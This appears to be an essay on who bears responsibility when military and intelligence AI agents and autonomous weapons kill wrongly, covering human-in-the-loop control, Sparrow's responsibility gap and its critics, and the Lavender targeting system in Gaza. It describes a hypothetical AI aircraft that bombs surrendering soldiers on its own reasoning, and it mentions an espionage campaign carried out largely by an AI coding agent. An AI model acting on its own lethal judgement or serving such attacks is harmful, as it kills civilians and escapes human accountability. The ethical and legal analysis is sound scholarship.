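# Human Responsibility for Operations Carried Out by Military and Intelligence AI Agents

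## Four decisions people make before an AI agent acts

An AI agent is a software system that pursues a goal over many steps, choosing actions and using tools without a person directing each one. Armed forces and intelligence services have begun to give agents parts of operations that their staff used to do by hand, such as sorting surveillance data, proposing targets or steering a drone. When people no longer direct each step, they influence the operation mostly through four earlier decisions: what to go after, how many people will check the agent's work, how the software works and when it may act. If such an operation kills the wrong people, the search for those responsible has to begin with these decisions.

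AI agents overlap with two older categories, autonomous weapon systems and decision-support systems. An autonomous weapon system selects and attacks targets without further human intervention once someone has activated it. It need not contain any AI. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), treats mines as a simple example. A decision-support system proposes targets or actions for a person to approve. The ICRC writes that the person who activates an autonomous weapon cannot determine in advance who or what it will strike, or exactly when and where. The same holds for much of what agents do.

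### The four prior decisions

In a hypothetical mission, a brigade wants to destroy the enemy's mobile air-defence radars in a valley, using twenty drones whose software can search for, recognise and attack targets. There is also a civilian weather radar in the valley. Before the first drone takes off, people will have made four decisions that shape what happens.

Target selection is the choice of the persons, objects or categories to attack or spy on. The brigade's staff choose radars and rule out trucks. The drones' software applies that choice by comparing sensor readings with a target profile, a description of the target in terms that a sensor can detect, such as a shape, a heat signature or a radar signal. The weather station may fit that profile as well as the enemy's equipment does. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), written for the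 UN expert group on autonomous weapons, asks states to confine such weapons to objects that are military by nature, for example tanks, warships and military radars, and to ban target profiles that represent people. It illustrates the danger with a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a time but has returned to purely civilian use when the weapon strikes.

Resource allocation covers how many people and systems, how much data and how much time an operation gets, including for checking. The brigade gives two analysts one evening to go through recent satellite images of the valley. The images show the weather station, but the analysts may run out of time before they reach it. *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain* (Bode, 2025) gives two reasons why armed forces turn to AI: people cannot review all the data that a picture of the battlefield requires, and many forces,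 including Japan's and Britain's, struggle to recruit and keep staff. Both reasons also weaken the checking. A headquarters that buys software because it has too few analysts will have few available to check what the software proposes.

Agent architecture consists of the agent's model, tools, memory and permissions, and the points at which it must stop and ask. The brigade's supplier might let the software fly the drones and rank the radars it finds, but add an authorisation gate, which withholds the command that arms the warhead until an officer confirms. Designers also decide whether the system keeps learning after launch. Users cannot properly predict or explain a weapon whose functioning changes once it is active. Bo, Bruun and Boulanin (2022) held a workshop at which representatives of some governments ruled out ever deploying such weapons, as they report in *Retaining Human Responsibility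 in the Development and Use of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute.

Release conditions set where and when an agent or weapon may act, what type of target it may act against, and which approvals it needs first. The brigade commander might permit attacks only between two and four in the morning, inside a ten-kilometre strip whose inhabitants have left. The ICRC holds that lawful use depends on limits like these. A commander who cannot choose the individual target must judge in advance every strike the weapon could make across the whole area and period, allowing for foreseeable changes between launch and impact. Each extra hour or square kilometre adds possible outcomes, until there are too many for anyone to think through.

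The four decisions depend on one another, and different people usually make them. Bo and colleagues point out that many people, both inside and outside the chain of command, shape the parameters for identifying and attacking targets, from the weapon's design to its activation. A loose decision can therefore make a strict one ineffective. For example, the brigade's two-hour window does not protect the weather station if its technicians work nights, and ruling out trucks does not protect them either.

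Whether this early control is enough is disputed. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3* records that in 2025 the chair of the UN expert group, Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, asked governments whether the law always requires human oversight while a weapon selects and engages its target, or whether people can in some situations exercise their judgement beforehand.

### In, on and off the loop

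People's remaining role during an operation is usually described by their place in a decision-making "loop". With a person in the loop, the system cannot use force until an operator authorises it, either by considering a specific target or by picking from a list. With a person on the loop, the system can detect targets and fire by itself while an operator watches and can intervene, though Bode notes that this may amount to a veto with a time limit. With people off the loop, no one takes part in or oversees the attack after launch.

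The line between "on the loop" and "off the loop" is blurry. The encyclopedia entry *Warfare* (2026) gives the example of a sentry gun that fires at anything moving in its zone. A soldier can switch it off, but the entry classes it as off the loop because it selects and engages targets without human involvement. The entry also places Phalanx, the US Navy's gun against incoming missiles, and Israel's Iron Dome off the loop. Both allow for human control, but no one can monitor and react as fast as they operate. The ICRC, discussing such weapons, stresses that a human operator supervises almost all autonomous weapons now in use and can step in, and that most of them operate only where civilians are absent.

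Being in the loop does not guarantee that a person exercises much judgement either. Bode argues that a person at the tail end of the process may provide only the appearance of control. One reason is automation bias, the tendency to trust a system's output over one's own reasoning, which grows under stress. Another is that focusing on the final click draws attention away from earlier stages, such as preparing the data. A crew that switches on a missile-defence gun in an empty stretch of sea may have exercised more judgement over who can die than an officer who approves names from a list all afternoon. For questions of responsibility, a person's place in the loop shows when they could have stepped in, but little about whether they had the means to decide well.

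Three pressures push people out of the later steps. The oldest is the need for speed, which is clearest in missile defence. Zampaglione, Fukai Sanchez and Castro (2026), in *The Governance Of AI-Driven Systems For The Military*, see it spreading to battlefield management, the software headquarters use to follow and direct a fight, where agents plan and act faster than people can process. They add that emergent behaviour, in which parts of a complex system interact in ways nobody programmed, can distort how the agent pursues its goal and lead to inaccurate targeting. An operator who cannot keep up with a system when it is working normally is unlikely to catch such a problem in time.

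The number of targets has a similar effect. If the twenty drones over the valley send back sixty possible targets and an officer has ten minutes to review them, that leaves ten seconds for each. The brigade can add officers, accept ten-second reviews, or drop the approval requirement. Someone makes that choice before the mission, when allocating resources or setting release conditions.

Jamming cuts the link through which an operator would see and steer. Valle (2026), in *Jamming tvinger frem KI-droner i Ukraina* ("Jamming brings on AI drones in Ukraine"), reports that pilots there still fly by hand but that neural networks recognise objects and steer the last stretch to the target. The Ukrainian presidential adviser Serhii Beskrestnov says in NV's *Jamming forces Russian drones to attack Kyiv chaotically* (2026) that electronic warfare around the capital has forced Russian drones to select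 targets with their on-board systems. UNITED24 Media's *Why Ukraine's Electronic Warfare Defenses Can't Stop Autonomous Shahed Drones* also relies on Beskrestnov, and reports that jamming stops the drones that need satellite navigation or a radio link while the autonomous ones still hit the city. He speaks for one of the warring parties, but it is easy to see why jamming that defeats remote control would give an attacker a reason to do without it.

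Jamming still leaves the attacker with alternatives, such as fibre-optic drones, which trail a cable that carries the pilot's commands and gives off no signal to jam. Vivdych (2026) reports in *20% to 70%* that they now make up 70 per cent of the drones that Ukraine's National Guard uses, up from about a fifth. The length of the cable makes them unsuitable for some missions. Where a cable would have worked, the absence of an operator at the moment of impact results from somebody's choice of equipment as well as from the enemy's jamming.

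### Four meanings of "responsible"

Suppose one of the brigade's drones hits the weather station and kills two technicians. "Who is responsible?" can then mean at least four things.

Responsibility can mean having caused the deaths. The drone caused them, and so did the engineer who built the recognition software, the staff officer who chose radars, the commander who drew the strip and even the battery manufacturer. Moral blame is narrower and applies only to someone who acted wrongly and could have known better, such as a planner who had a map showing the station but never opened it.

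Legal liability depends on whether someone broke a particular rule in the way the rule describes, so it does not always match moral blame. The planner who did not open the map may deserve blame without having committed a war crime, and the state may be liable for the attack even if no individual in it did anything morally wrong. Zampaglione and colleagues fear that using AI in value judgements will widen this gap between legal and moral responsibility.

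Accountability is the duty to explain one's decisions to a body that can judge them and impose consequences. It fails if nobody investigates, even when someone is clearly guilty. An inquiry can also be useful when no one is guilty, for instance if it leads to a tighter target profile. Bo and colleagues draw a related distinction between looking forward, at what the law requires people to do, and looking back, at who answers for a breach. They found that governments had debated the first at length and the second much less.

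Blame and criminal liability both depend on what a person could foresee. The most common view among the lawyers whom Bo and colleagues consulted was that no individual bears criminal responsibility for a weapon's unforeseeable behaviour. On that view, criminal responsibility depends on which accidents testing and training should have revealed. The entry *Warfare* suggests that the person who decided to use the weapon is a better candidate for blame than the weapon itself, but concedes that this can seem unfair when the weapon does something nobody wanted. The philosopher Robert Sparrow starts from that unfairness in describing a "responsibility gap", a harm for which no person can fairly be held responsible.

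### Who can bear responsibility

Governments in the UN expert group agree that no one can transfer accountability to a machine. Accountability therefore stays with people and states, under two bodies of law. The law of armed conflict forbids attacks on civilians and attacks whose expected civilian harm is excessive against the military advantage, and it requires precautions in attack. Criminal law punishes only the serious breaches that count as war crimes, and guilt depends on the accused's state of mind. The Rome Statute, the founding treaty of the International Criminal Court, requires intent and knowledge. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires that the accused acted "wilfully", which includes recklessness according to the ICRC's commentary and international tribunals, though lawyers still dispute this. A user who foresaw that an attack might be indiscriminate and launched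 it anyway could therefore be guilty under the Protocol but not under the Statute, while a user who was only negligent would not be guilty under either.

Drawing mainly on Bo and colleagues, one can set out the demands on each possible bearer as follows.

- The operator, who launches or supervises the system, must judge whether the attack is lawful and cannot leave that judgement to the machine. He or she commits a war crime by intentionally attacking civilians, for instance by launching a weapon in order to kill them.
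- The commander must assess in advance all the strikes that the system could make while it is active. Criminal law reaches the commander's own unlawful orders and, through command responsibility, the crimes of subordinates that he or she failed to prevent or punish.
- The planner, who picks targets and prepares the attack, must take feasible steps to verify them and to spare civilians. Ordering a war crime or deliberately assisting one is punishable, while a careless omission is at most a matter for national law or military discipline.
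- The designer works under a prohibition on weapons that no one can direct at a specific military objective, which binds the state that commissions the work. Prosecutors could charge a designer with aiding a war crime, but the Rome Statute requires that he or she acted for the purpose of facilitating it.
- The supplier, if it is a private company, makes the state liable for its breaches only where it acts on the state's instructions or under its direction or control, or where the state adopts the conduct as its own. The Rome Statute covers natural persons alone, so a case would have to name individual managers or engineers.
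- The state must train its forces, give them legal advisers and, if it has joined Additional Protocol I, review new weapons before use. It does not stand trial for war crimes, but it must investigate and prosecute them, and its own liability for a breach does not generally depend on proof of fault.

In practice, responsibility for these decisions is less neatly divided than the list suggests. Lawyers disagree on whether the law holds a single commander responsible for the decision to use an autonomous weapon or lets the whole chain of command share that responsibility. Under either reading, the commander relies on others. Users may assume that those who tested the weapon and wrote its manual acted in good faith, since no one can know everything. If everyone in the chain reasonably relies on the person before them, a mistake can pass through the whole chain without anyone intending or noticing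 it. Bo and colleagues conclude that the state has its own responsibility to organise the chain properly. They also think the technology could help somewhat, because digital logs could record who set which parameter and when, although the opacity of machine learning makes it harder to explain why the weapon then acted as it did.

### The order of the cases

The cases range from a person approving every strike to no person being involved after launch. In the first, from Gaza, the Israeli system Lavender proposed people as targets and officers approved the attacks. In the strike on a school in Minab, Iran, the main issue is how much staff, data and time were available for checking targets. In the Pentagon's Agent Network, it is how the design of agents moves decisions away from the people who used to make them. In the espionage campaign of 2025, Claude Code, a programming agent made by Anthropic,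 did most of the work and its users stepped in at a few points. The last two cases are a Ukrainian drone test in 2024 and a Russian drone that killed three civilians in July 2026. The reports describe no human involvement in the attack after launch, so the question in both cases is what people decided beforehand.

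## Robert Sparrow's argument that no one can be blamed, and the replies

The term "responsibility gap" comes from the philosopher Andreas Matthias, who used it in 2004 for machines that learn. The core idea, as Simpson and Müller (2015) explain in *Just War and Robots’ Killings*, is that nobody can fully predict what a system will do when engineers design it to adapt to its surroundings. Himmelreich (2019), in *Responsibility for Killer Robots*, quotes Matthias's conclusion that "nobody has enough control over the machine's actions" to take responsibility for them. Robert Sparrow made a similar argument about weapons in *Killer Robots* (2007). *Killer Robots* neither cites Matthias nor uses the term, but later writers usually discuss the two together.

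### The bombing of the surrendering soldiers

Sparrow imagines a pilotless aircraft, directed by a sophisticated AI, that bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons and clearly want to surrender. The attack involves no targeting error or confusion in the orders. The AI knows the situation and has a reason for the attack, though not one that could justify it. Perhaps it has calculated that guarding the prisoners would take too many resources, or it wants to frighten the enemy troops who are watching. A human pilot who did this would face a war crimes charge, and Sparrow asks who should stand trial when there is no pilot.

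Sparrow stipulates that nothing malfunctioned because he wants a case in which the machine worked and the choice was its own. If a sensor had mistaken raised hands for raised rifles, an inquiry could ask who had tested it. In a note, however, he allows that the machine's "reasons" may only be an observer's way of describing a calculation over factors that its programmers told it to weigh, such as preserving friendly forces or attacking enemy morale. That concession weakens the example, because people who program a weapon to give weight to attacking enemy morale are partly responsible for what it does to frighten the enemy.

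### Why nobody seems to be at fault

Sparrow begins from the premise that a war can be fought justly only if someone can bear moral and legal responsibility for the deaths in it, and for civilian deaths in particular. He argues that an army that kills people without anyone answering for it treats them like vermin, and that the relatives of the dead are entitled to know who was responsible and why. He adds that the other rules of war, such as the rule against attacking civilians, presuppose a person to whom they apply, and that without such a person there is nobody to prosecute. Sparrow accepts that nobody will answer for some individual accidents, but he objects to weapons that typically have this result, including anti-personnel mines.

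Sparrow then looks for someone to blame for the bombing. The programmers are at fault if they were negligent, but they may not have been. They may have warned the buyers that the weapon sometimes attacks the wrong targets, and then whoever sends it into battle anyway takes over the responsibility. More importantly, a system that learns from experience can make choices that its programmers neither predicted nor encouraged. Sparrow compares blaming the programmers to blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.

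Armed forces prefer to hold the commanding officer responsible, as they do with artillery. An officer who orders long-range fire accepts that some shells will land off target and answers for the people they kill. Sparrow agrees that this works for existing weapons, but he thinks it stops working once a weapon really chooses its own targets, because the officer's orders then influence its actions without determining them. Punishing the officer would mean punishing one agent for another's decision. He admits that it remains somewhat mysterious in what sense the machine "could" have chosen differently.

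The remaining candidate for blame is the machine itself. Sparrow holds that docking its wages, locking it up or destroying it would not be punishment unless the machine suffered, and suffered in a way that would move us. We would also have to feel that we had done it a serious wrong if it later turned out to be innocent. A machine that met these conditions would be a moral person. Sending it to war would then be no better than sending a human soldier, and the army would have lost its reason for building the machine.

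Sparrow compares AI weapons to child soldiers, who can make decisions that no adult controls and yet be too young to bear the blame for them. He expects AI weapons to become similarly autonomous without becoming responsible for what they do, and to stay that way for the foreseeable future. An army that uses them must then either hold nobody responsible for some deaths or punish an officer for something the officer did not control.

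Sparrow thinks that requiring a person to approve each attack would avoid the problem only for a time, because faster combat and vulnerable radio links will lead militaries to drop the requirement. He also saw that approval may not solve the problem. If software wrongly tells a fighter pilot that an aircraft is hostile, it is unclear how far the pilot is responsible for shooting it down. Officers who approve targets from a list drawn up by software are in much the same position.

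### Agents that decide but cannot be blamed

Robillard (2017), in *What the Present Debate About Autonomous Weapons is Getting Wrong*, denies that any weapon can fall into Sparrow's zone, where neither people nor the weapon can be held responsible. A weapon either is a moral agent, able to guide itself by moral reasons, or it is not. If it is not, its apparent choices come from the earlier choices of the people who wrote its software and put it to use. Each of them is responsible to the extent that they knew or should have known what harm they were contributing to, and could have acted otherwise. If no one could have foreseen the harm, it was an accident like any other unforeseeable equipment failure. If the weapon is a moral agent, it is itself responsible, and we would also have to ask whether we may switch it off or make it fight for us.

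Robillard sees no moral difference between a set of decision procedures that runs as software and the same set carried out by workers in an institution. If the institution's procedures led to the bombing of prisoners, investigators would ask who wrote the procedures and who kept applying them. He worries that talk of a responsibility gap discourages designers and soldiers from asking the same questions about themselves.

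The journal article *No Such Thing as Killer Robots* (2017) calls it incoherent to suppose that a machine makes genuine decisions without being responsible for them. But the idea is coherent, since a ten-year-old makes genuine decisions and is not fully responsible for them. The better question is whether the existence of such a machine excuses the people who armed it.

Simpson and Müller argue that Sparrow's comparison with child soldiers counts against his claim that commanders cannot be blamed for what autonomous weapons do. They accept that a child can kill without anyone being fully responsible. In 1993 two ten-year-old boys abducted and killed a British toddler, James Bulger, and if their parents could not have foreseen it, then no one was fully responsible for his death. But child soldiers are different, because adults gave them their weapons. Joseph Kony, whose Lord's Resistance Army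 abducted and armed children in and around Uganda, is responsible for the killings they carried out, and so are his adult lieutenants. Kony's purposes were evil, but the argument also covers people whose purposes are not. Someone who lets a learner drive alone is negligent even if the purpose of the trip is harmless, and is responsible if the learner crashes. By the same reasoning, an army that gives weapons to a machine of limited competence is responsible for the result.

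### How often a weapon may fail

Most weapons will be simpler than Sparrow's aircraft, and when they kill the wrong people, it will be through error. For these weapons, Simpson and Müller borrow an idea from engineering. A bridge has a tolerance level, which is how reliable it must be given its cost, its benefits and who would bear the harm if it failed. If a seven-ton truck brings down a bridge with a five-ton limit, the driver is responsible. If the bridge falls because there was too much sand in the concrete, the engineer is responsible, and probably the inspector too. But if the bridge met a reasonable standard and fell in a flood that comes once in 300 years, perhaps nobody is responsible.

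For weapons, this means that public authorities must set the standard, engineers must build to it, and commanders must use the weapon only under the conditions it assumes. Anyone who fails in their task is to blame for the civilians who die as a result. Even if everyone does their part, some civilians may die. Simpson and Müller give the example of a permissible weapon that attacks one non-combatant for every hundred combatants. No one would be to blame for those deaths, although the victims had a right not to be attacked and someone may owe compensation.

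Letting an army plan for such deaths may seem outrageous, especially when it does so to protect its own soldiers. Simpson and Müller test this objection with figures from the philosopher James Lenman. Suppose that 20 million people each face a 1 in 500,000 risk of death, so 40 deaths are expected. One policy halves the risk for everyone, which leaves 20 expected deaths. Another leaves only 11, but raises the risk for one million of those people to 1 in 100,000. The second policy saves more lives but is still unfair to that million, because their risk is five times what it would have been if nobody had acted.

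Simpson and Müller argue that robot weapons need not be like the second policy. Let r₁ be the risk that an enemy civilian dies unjustly when only human soldiers fight, and r₂ the same risk when robots fight too. If r₂ is smaller than r₁, both civilians and soldiers are safer, and no one has been sacrificed for anyone else. Simpson and Müller also require r₂ to be as low as the technology allows.

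This argument replaces Sparrow's question about blame with one about risk, which is hard to answer in practice. Experts disagree about whether robots would make fewer wrongful attacks, and nobody can observe how many civilians human soldiers would have killed in the same operation. The comparison also has to cover the whole campaign. If a weapon makes half as many errors per strike but is so cheap that the army strikes four times as often, civilians face twice the risk. An army that never set a standard, or never counted its errors, cannot use this argument to excuse the deaths.

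### What the commander controls

Even where no one deserves blame, someone may still owe an explanation. Himmelreich uses this distinction to defend the view that commanders are responsible for what autonomous weapons do. He grants Sparrow that responsibility requires control, and he defines control strictly. A person controls an outcome if there is an order that meets two conditions:

1. If the person gave the order, the outcome would occur in all relevantly similar situations.
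2. If the person did not give it, the outcome would not occur in any of them.

A commander who sends a reliable weapon to bomb a particular compound controls whether it is bombed. If the commander instead sends a weapon to patrol a region and attack legitimate targets, he or she does not control which truck it hits, because the weapon would have selected a different target in a slightly different situation. But the commander does control whether anyone in the region faces the risk of attack, and Himmelreich holds that this is enough to be responsible for taking that risk. He compares the commander to a killer who has two victims at his mercy and starts a machine that kills one of them at random. No one would deny that the killer was responsible, even though he did not control which victim died.

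Commanders, unlike the killer, usually mean well, so Himmelreich adds the example of a mountain rescue. An injured climber will die without help, and the head of the rescue service sends out a team although the attempt is dangerous. The climber and one of the rescuers die. The head of the service may have done nothing wrong, but must still explain the decision and perhaps apologise. Whether the head is also to blame depends on further facts, such as what evidence was available. A commander of autonomous weapons is in the same position, and cannot claim to be surprised when they attack the wrong people, because it is well known that this sometimes happens and armies test the weapons to learn how often.

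The argument works because its condition for control is easy to meet. Anyone who is free to decide whether to launch a weapon controls the risk in this sense, even without knowing how large the risk is. If a supplier tells the brigade commander from the earlier example that the drones misidentify one radar in ten thousand, and the true figure is one in a hundred, the commander still controls the launch and has to answer for it, but most of the blame lies with the supplier. Himmelreich leaves open when a commander is blameworthy and how unlikely an outcome can be and still count as part of the risk the commander took.

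### Meaningful human control

Knowledge of this kind is central to the idea of "meaningful human control", the principle that people rather than computers should remain in control of decisions to use lethal force, and so be morally responsible for them. Wood (2026) traces the phrase to Richard Moyes of the campaign group Article 36, who used it in 2013 without explaining in detail what it required. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) set out to supply a theory of such control. Like Bode, they hold that having a person in the loop is not enough.

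Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven start from an account of ordinary human action by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza. On this account, we are responsible for an action if the process that led to it could respond to good reasons and was our own. A man with a severe fear of open spaces may see good reason to help someone lying in the street but be unable to act on that reason because he cannot go out. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat a weapon as part of the process by which soldiers act, and derive two conditions for controlling it.

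The first is tracking, which requires the system to respond both to the relevant facts and to the moral reasons of the people who design and use it. For example, it must detect children at the target if, and only if, they are there, and it must call off the attack if their presence gives the soldiers using it a reason to do so. The brigade's drones don't track the facts, since they mistake a weather station for an enemy radar. Sparrow's aircraft detects that the soldiers have surrendered, but it fails to track moral reasons because it acts as it would have if they hadn't.

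The second condition, tracing, is that it must always be possible to trace what the system does back to at least one person in the chain of design and use who has a proper moral understanding of it. An officer who signs the launch order without knowing what the weapon can and cannot recognise would not meet this condition, so someone else in the chain would have to meet it.

Designers and armies have to meet these conditions before they use a weapon. Sparrow's responsibility gap does not arise if they do, but otherwise the weapon is not under meaningful control. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven expect autonomous weapons to fail the tracking condition. A system that meets both conditions could still behave badly, for example by carrying out the wishes of a war criminal. Tracking also does not require perfection, so someone has to decide how reliable a system must be, as with Simpson and Müller's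 tolerance level.

### Limits set before launch

Wood thinks that tracking demands too much. Suppose he sets the thermostat in his office and forgets that a visiting colleague has an illness that makes cold dangerous. The thermostat does not respond to the moral reason to turn up the heat, but he still controls it and has used it carelessly. International law likewise requires the people who use weapons, not the weapons themselves, to recognise moral reasons.

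He concludes that people can keep meaningful control over a weapon that no one supervises after launch by limiting beforehand what it can do. His example is an anti-tank weapon that finds its targets by radar, engine noise and ground vibrations. It can tell tanks from cars but not from bulldozers or heavy farm machinery. Users who know this can keep it away from farmland, or launch it at night, when farmers are at home but enemy tanks are still deployed. They can also limit its range and program it to switch itself off after an hour. Kate Devitt proposes advance directives, in which people would record such limits before a mission.

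Wood distinguishes systems that extend their users' will from systems onto which users offload it. He adds that requiring direct control over every attack would outlaw missile defences that have been in use for decades. However, his case rests on the strong assumptions that users act in good faith and know the weapon's weaknesses, and that the weapon does not keep learning after launch. Seumas Miller, another philosopher, accepts that even an unpredictable weapon may be permissible under restricted conditions, but would prohibit weapons with no one in the loop.

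Limits set in advance help least in cases like that of Sparrow's soldiers, who were legitimate targets until they laid down their weapons. Restrictions on where and when the weapon could attack would not have protected them, because they were in the right place at the right time and only their conduct changed during the mission. Wood's approach would not have saved them, but it still holds responsible whoever sent a weapon that could not respond to surrender into a place where people might surrender. The approach looks much stronger for weapons that attack only tanks or radars, the kind of restriction that the Red Cross recommends.

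### Accepting responsibility in advance

Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, accept Sparrow's view that someone must be responsible for everything done in a war. They suggest that even if nobody controls exactly what an autonomous weapon does, a person of sufficiently high standing could sign what they call a "blank check" and take responsibility for whatever it does.

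In 2022 Mariarosaria Taddeo and Alexander Blanchard argued that responsibility must be fair to the person who bears it, and that the person must accept it as a judgement on their own moral character. Since no one can fully predict what an autonomous weapon will do, whoever accepts responsibility for it takes a "moral gambit", knowing that something unforeseen may happen and hoping that it will do no undue harm. Taddeo and Blanchard think this gambit can be justified for non-lethal weapons but not for lethal ones.

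Accepting responsibility in advance answers part of Sparrow's worry about the officer, who can hardly complain of unfairness after volunteering. This holds only if the officer knew roughly how large the risk was and was free to refuse, which is doubtful in an organisation that runs on orders. Acceptance does less for the victims' families. A general who accepted responsibility can resign or apologise, but may be unable to tell them why the weapon targeted a particular house. Acceptance may also take the place of an inquiry, so that the people who made the mistakes go on as before.

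### Schwarz's objection to a question of compliance

Most of these replies treat responsibility as something an army can secure through standards, parameters and sign-offs. The political theorist Elke Schwarz distrusts that approach. In *The Ethics of Responsibility in a World of Military AI* (2026), she criticizes the debate for concentrating on building "responsible" systems and making them comply with the law of war, although what is lawful is not always ethical. She derives the word "responsibility" from the Latin for pledging something in return, and takes it to describe a relation between people, in which those who use force regard everyone it affects as a human being and not as a data point. She wants us to ask whether what we are doing now is likely to lead to a more violent future, rather than what would make a weapon legally compliant.

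Schwarz's objection is strongest against arguments that rely only on the law, such as Wood's reply that no treaty requires the tracking condition. It is less damaging to Simpson and Müller, whose standard is moral and may be stricter than the law. But they too take the war as given and ask how to distribute its risks. Schwarz asks whether the weapons make war more likely or more deadly, and a commander could be entirely answerable for each strike even if nobody had considered that question. Like Sparrow, she thinks we owe the people we kill something that a low error rate does not provide.

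### Which premises survive

Sparrow's claim that machines cannot be blamed has held up best. None of his critics proposes blaming a weapon, and Robillard considers the possibility only for a kind of machine he does not think we have. The claim about programmers survives in the limited form Sparrow gave it. Programmers who tested a weapon properly and disclosed its faults are not to blame for everything it later does, but those who were negligent are.

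The claim about commanders fails as a general rule. Sparrow infers that an officer who did not control the bombing is not responsible for it. But control over the risk is enough to make an officer answerable, and arming an agent that is not competent to fight is grounds for blame. The claim still holds for officers who had no real choice or were misled about the danger.

The requirement that someone be responsible for each death is too strict if it means that someone must deserve blame, and Sparrow's own allowance for accidents already loosens it. It is reasonable if it means that someone must be able to explain and justify the decision to take the risk. An army can meet that demand with an autonomous weapon if a person who understood the weapon made the decision. Convicting that person of a crime would usually also require proof of intent. Sparrow took a more moderate view in *Robots and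 Respect* (2016), where he found the case against autonomous weapons weaker than many critics had supposed but still sufficient to support a ban.

Even if people can be blamed in principle, when many are involved it becomes very hard in practice to establish how much each of them should answer for. A reader who commented on Robillard's post pointed out that one group may train the software and another may set the rules by which it fires, and that neither contribution would have caused the deaths without the other.

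## Lavender in Gaza: error rates and casualty limits set in advance

Lavender is a computer system that the Israeli military used in Gaza and that, according to officers who worked with it, rated people by how likely they were to be militants. It was a decision-support system, so a person approved every strike. +972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (2024), an investigation by the journalist Yuval Abraham for the magazine and its Hebrew sister site Local Call, relies on six unnamed intelligence officers who served in the war that began with Hamas's attack on Israel on 7 October 2023. They said that before any officer looked at a name, the army had already decided how many mistakes and bystander deaths it would accept. The Israeli military denies much of this.

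### How a name reached the list

In earlier wars, the Israeli army bombed people in their homes only if they were senior commanders. There were a few dozen of them, and an officer gathered evidence on each one. After 7 October, the army extended the practice to every member of Hamas's military wing, tens of thousands of people whom Israel had not routinely tracked.

Lavender made a list of that size possible. Its developers trained it on data about known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, a smaller group. It then searched surveillance data on most of Gaza's 2.3 million inhabitants for the same characteristics and gave almost everyone a rating from 1 to 100. A 2021 book by the commander of Unit 8200, an Israeli intelligence unit, describes a similar machine and gives examples of suspicious characteristics, such as sharing a WhatsApp group with a known militant or changing phones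 every few months.

Someone still had to set the threshold, the rating at which a person became a target. The list held 37,000 names at its peak, but the number rose and fell with the threshold. A senior officer, whom +972 Magazine calls B., said that his superiors shouted at the staff to bring more targets, and that on days without targets they attacked at a lower threshold. When the army defined a Hamas operative more broadly, the system began to propose police officers and civil defence workers as targets. This was partly because the training data included employees of the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry.

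About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred names by hand and found that Lavender was right about 90 per cent of them. The army then let officers adopt the list without examining the intelligence behind it. B. said he spent about 20 seconds on each name, just long enough to make sure that the target was a man, because the military wings have no women. Another program, Where's Daddy?, tracked the people on the list and alerted an officer when they entered their homes. (A third system, the Gospel, proposes buildings instead of people.)

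The officers also described fixed limits on civilian deaths. One source said the army permitted up to 15 for each junior militant, and another said up to 20. The army permitted more than 100 for a few senior commanders. It usually attacked junior militants with unguided bombs, which are cheaper and bring down the whole house.

### The denial and the later evidence

The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) told *The Guardian* in April 2024 that Lavender is "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence, and denied using any AI system that tries to predict whether a person is a terrorist. A longer IDF account (2024, last updated October 2026) sets out the required procedure. An analyst identifies the target, an authorised intelligence officer approves it, and a commander decides on the strike after weighing the expected harm to civilians in that case. According to the IDF, a person's presence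 in Lavender can never be the sole ground for an attack.

These statements mostly describe rules, while the officers described what they did, so both accounts could be accurate. The denial about prediction is harder to reconcile with the evidence. +972 Magazine obtained footage of a 2023 lecture in which the head of Unit 8200's data science and AI centre explained how a system rates people by their similarity to known militants.

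The most extensive later evidence comes from the *New York Times*, whose reporters interviewed more than 100 soldiers and officials. *Israel loosened its rules to bomb Hamas fighters, killing many more civilians* (Kingsley, 2024) reports that at 1 p.m. on 7 October 2023 the military leadership authorised mid-ranking officers to attack even the lowest-ranking fighters and to endanger up to 20 civilians in each strike. In previous conflicts with Hamas, the limit had often been zero, sometimes five and rarely ten or more. The military acknowledged changing its rules of engagement but said they remained lawful. In November 2023 it began to require special permission to endanger more than ten civilians in strikes on low-ranking militants who posed no imminent threat.

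Kingsley's reporting on Lavender partly supports each side. Sixteen soldiers and officials described databases, one of them code-named Lavender, that listed the phone numbers and addresses of suspected militants. This sounds more like the IDF's version than a system that scores people. But three officers said that some units treated anyone listed in Lavender as a confirmed militant. The military replied that this was never its policy and that superiors would have overruled any analyst who did it. Officers elsewhere said they confirmed a target only after overhearing the person talk about their role in Hamas's military wing.

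The casualty limit is therefore well established, and there is good evidence that some units relied on the list alone, but the 37,000 names and the 10 per cent error rate still rest on Abraham's sources. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, a commentary from a British defence think tank, notes that outsiders cannot fully check such claims unless the IDF opens its systems to them. The sources also disagree about timing. One said the mass bombing of junior militants lasted only the first week or two, but the army reportedly gave its general approval for the list about two weeks into the war. If both are right, fewer strikes relied on the unchecked list than the headline numbers suggest.

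### What the numbers made foreseeable

At an error rate of 10 per cent, a list of 37,000 names would be expected to include 3,700 people by mistake. Anyone who knew the result of the sample could have calculated this number before the first name reached an approving officer, but could not have known which names were wrong. If the sample contained 300 names, the true error rate was probably between about 7 and 13 per cent, which corresponds to roughly 2,500 to 5,000 people. It is not known how many of the wrongly listed people the army attacked.

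There are two reasons to think 3,700 is too low. The sample measured affiliation with Hamas, which also ran Gaza's ministries and police, so marking a clerk may have counted as a correct result. And a lower threshold adds people who resemble known militants less closely, so the error rate probably rose on days when targets ran short.

The check for women could not remove most of these errors. Even if half of the 3,700 were women and the officers caught every one, 1,850 men would remain. In fact, B. said most mistakes occurred when a militant had given his phone to a son, an older brother or some other man. Checking each name for half an hour instead of 20 seconds would have taken ninety times as much staff time, and the army chose not to do this for junior militants.

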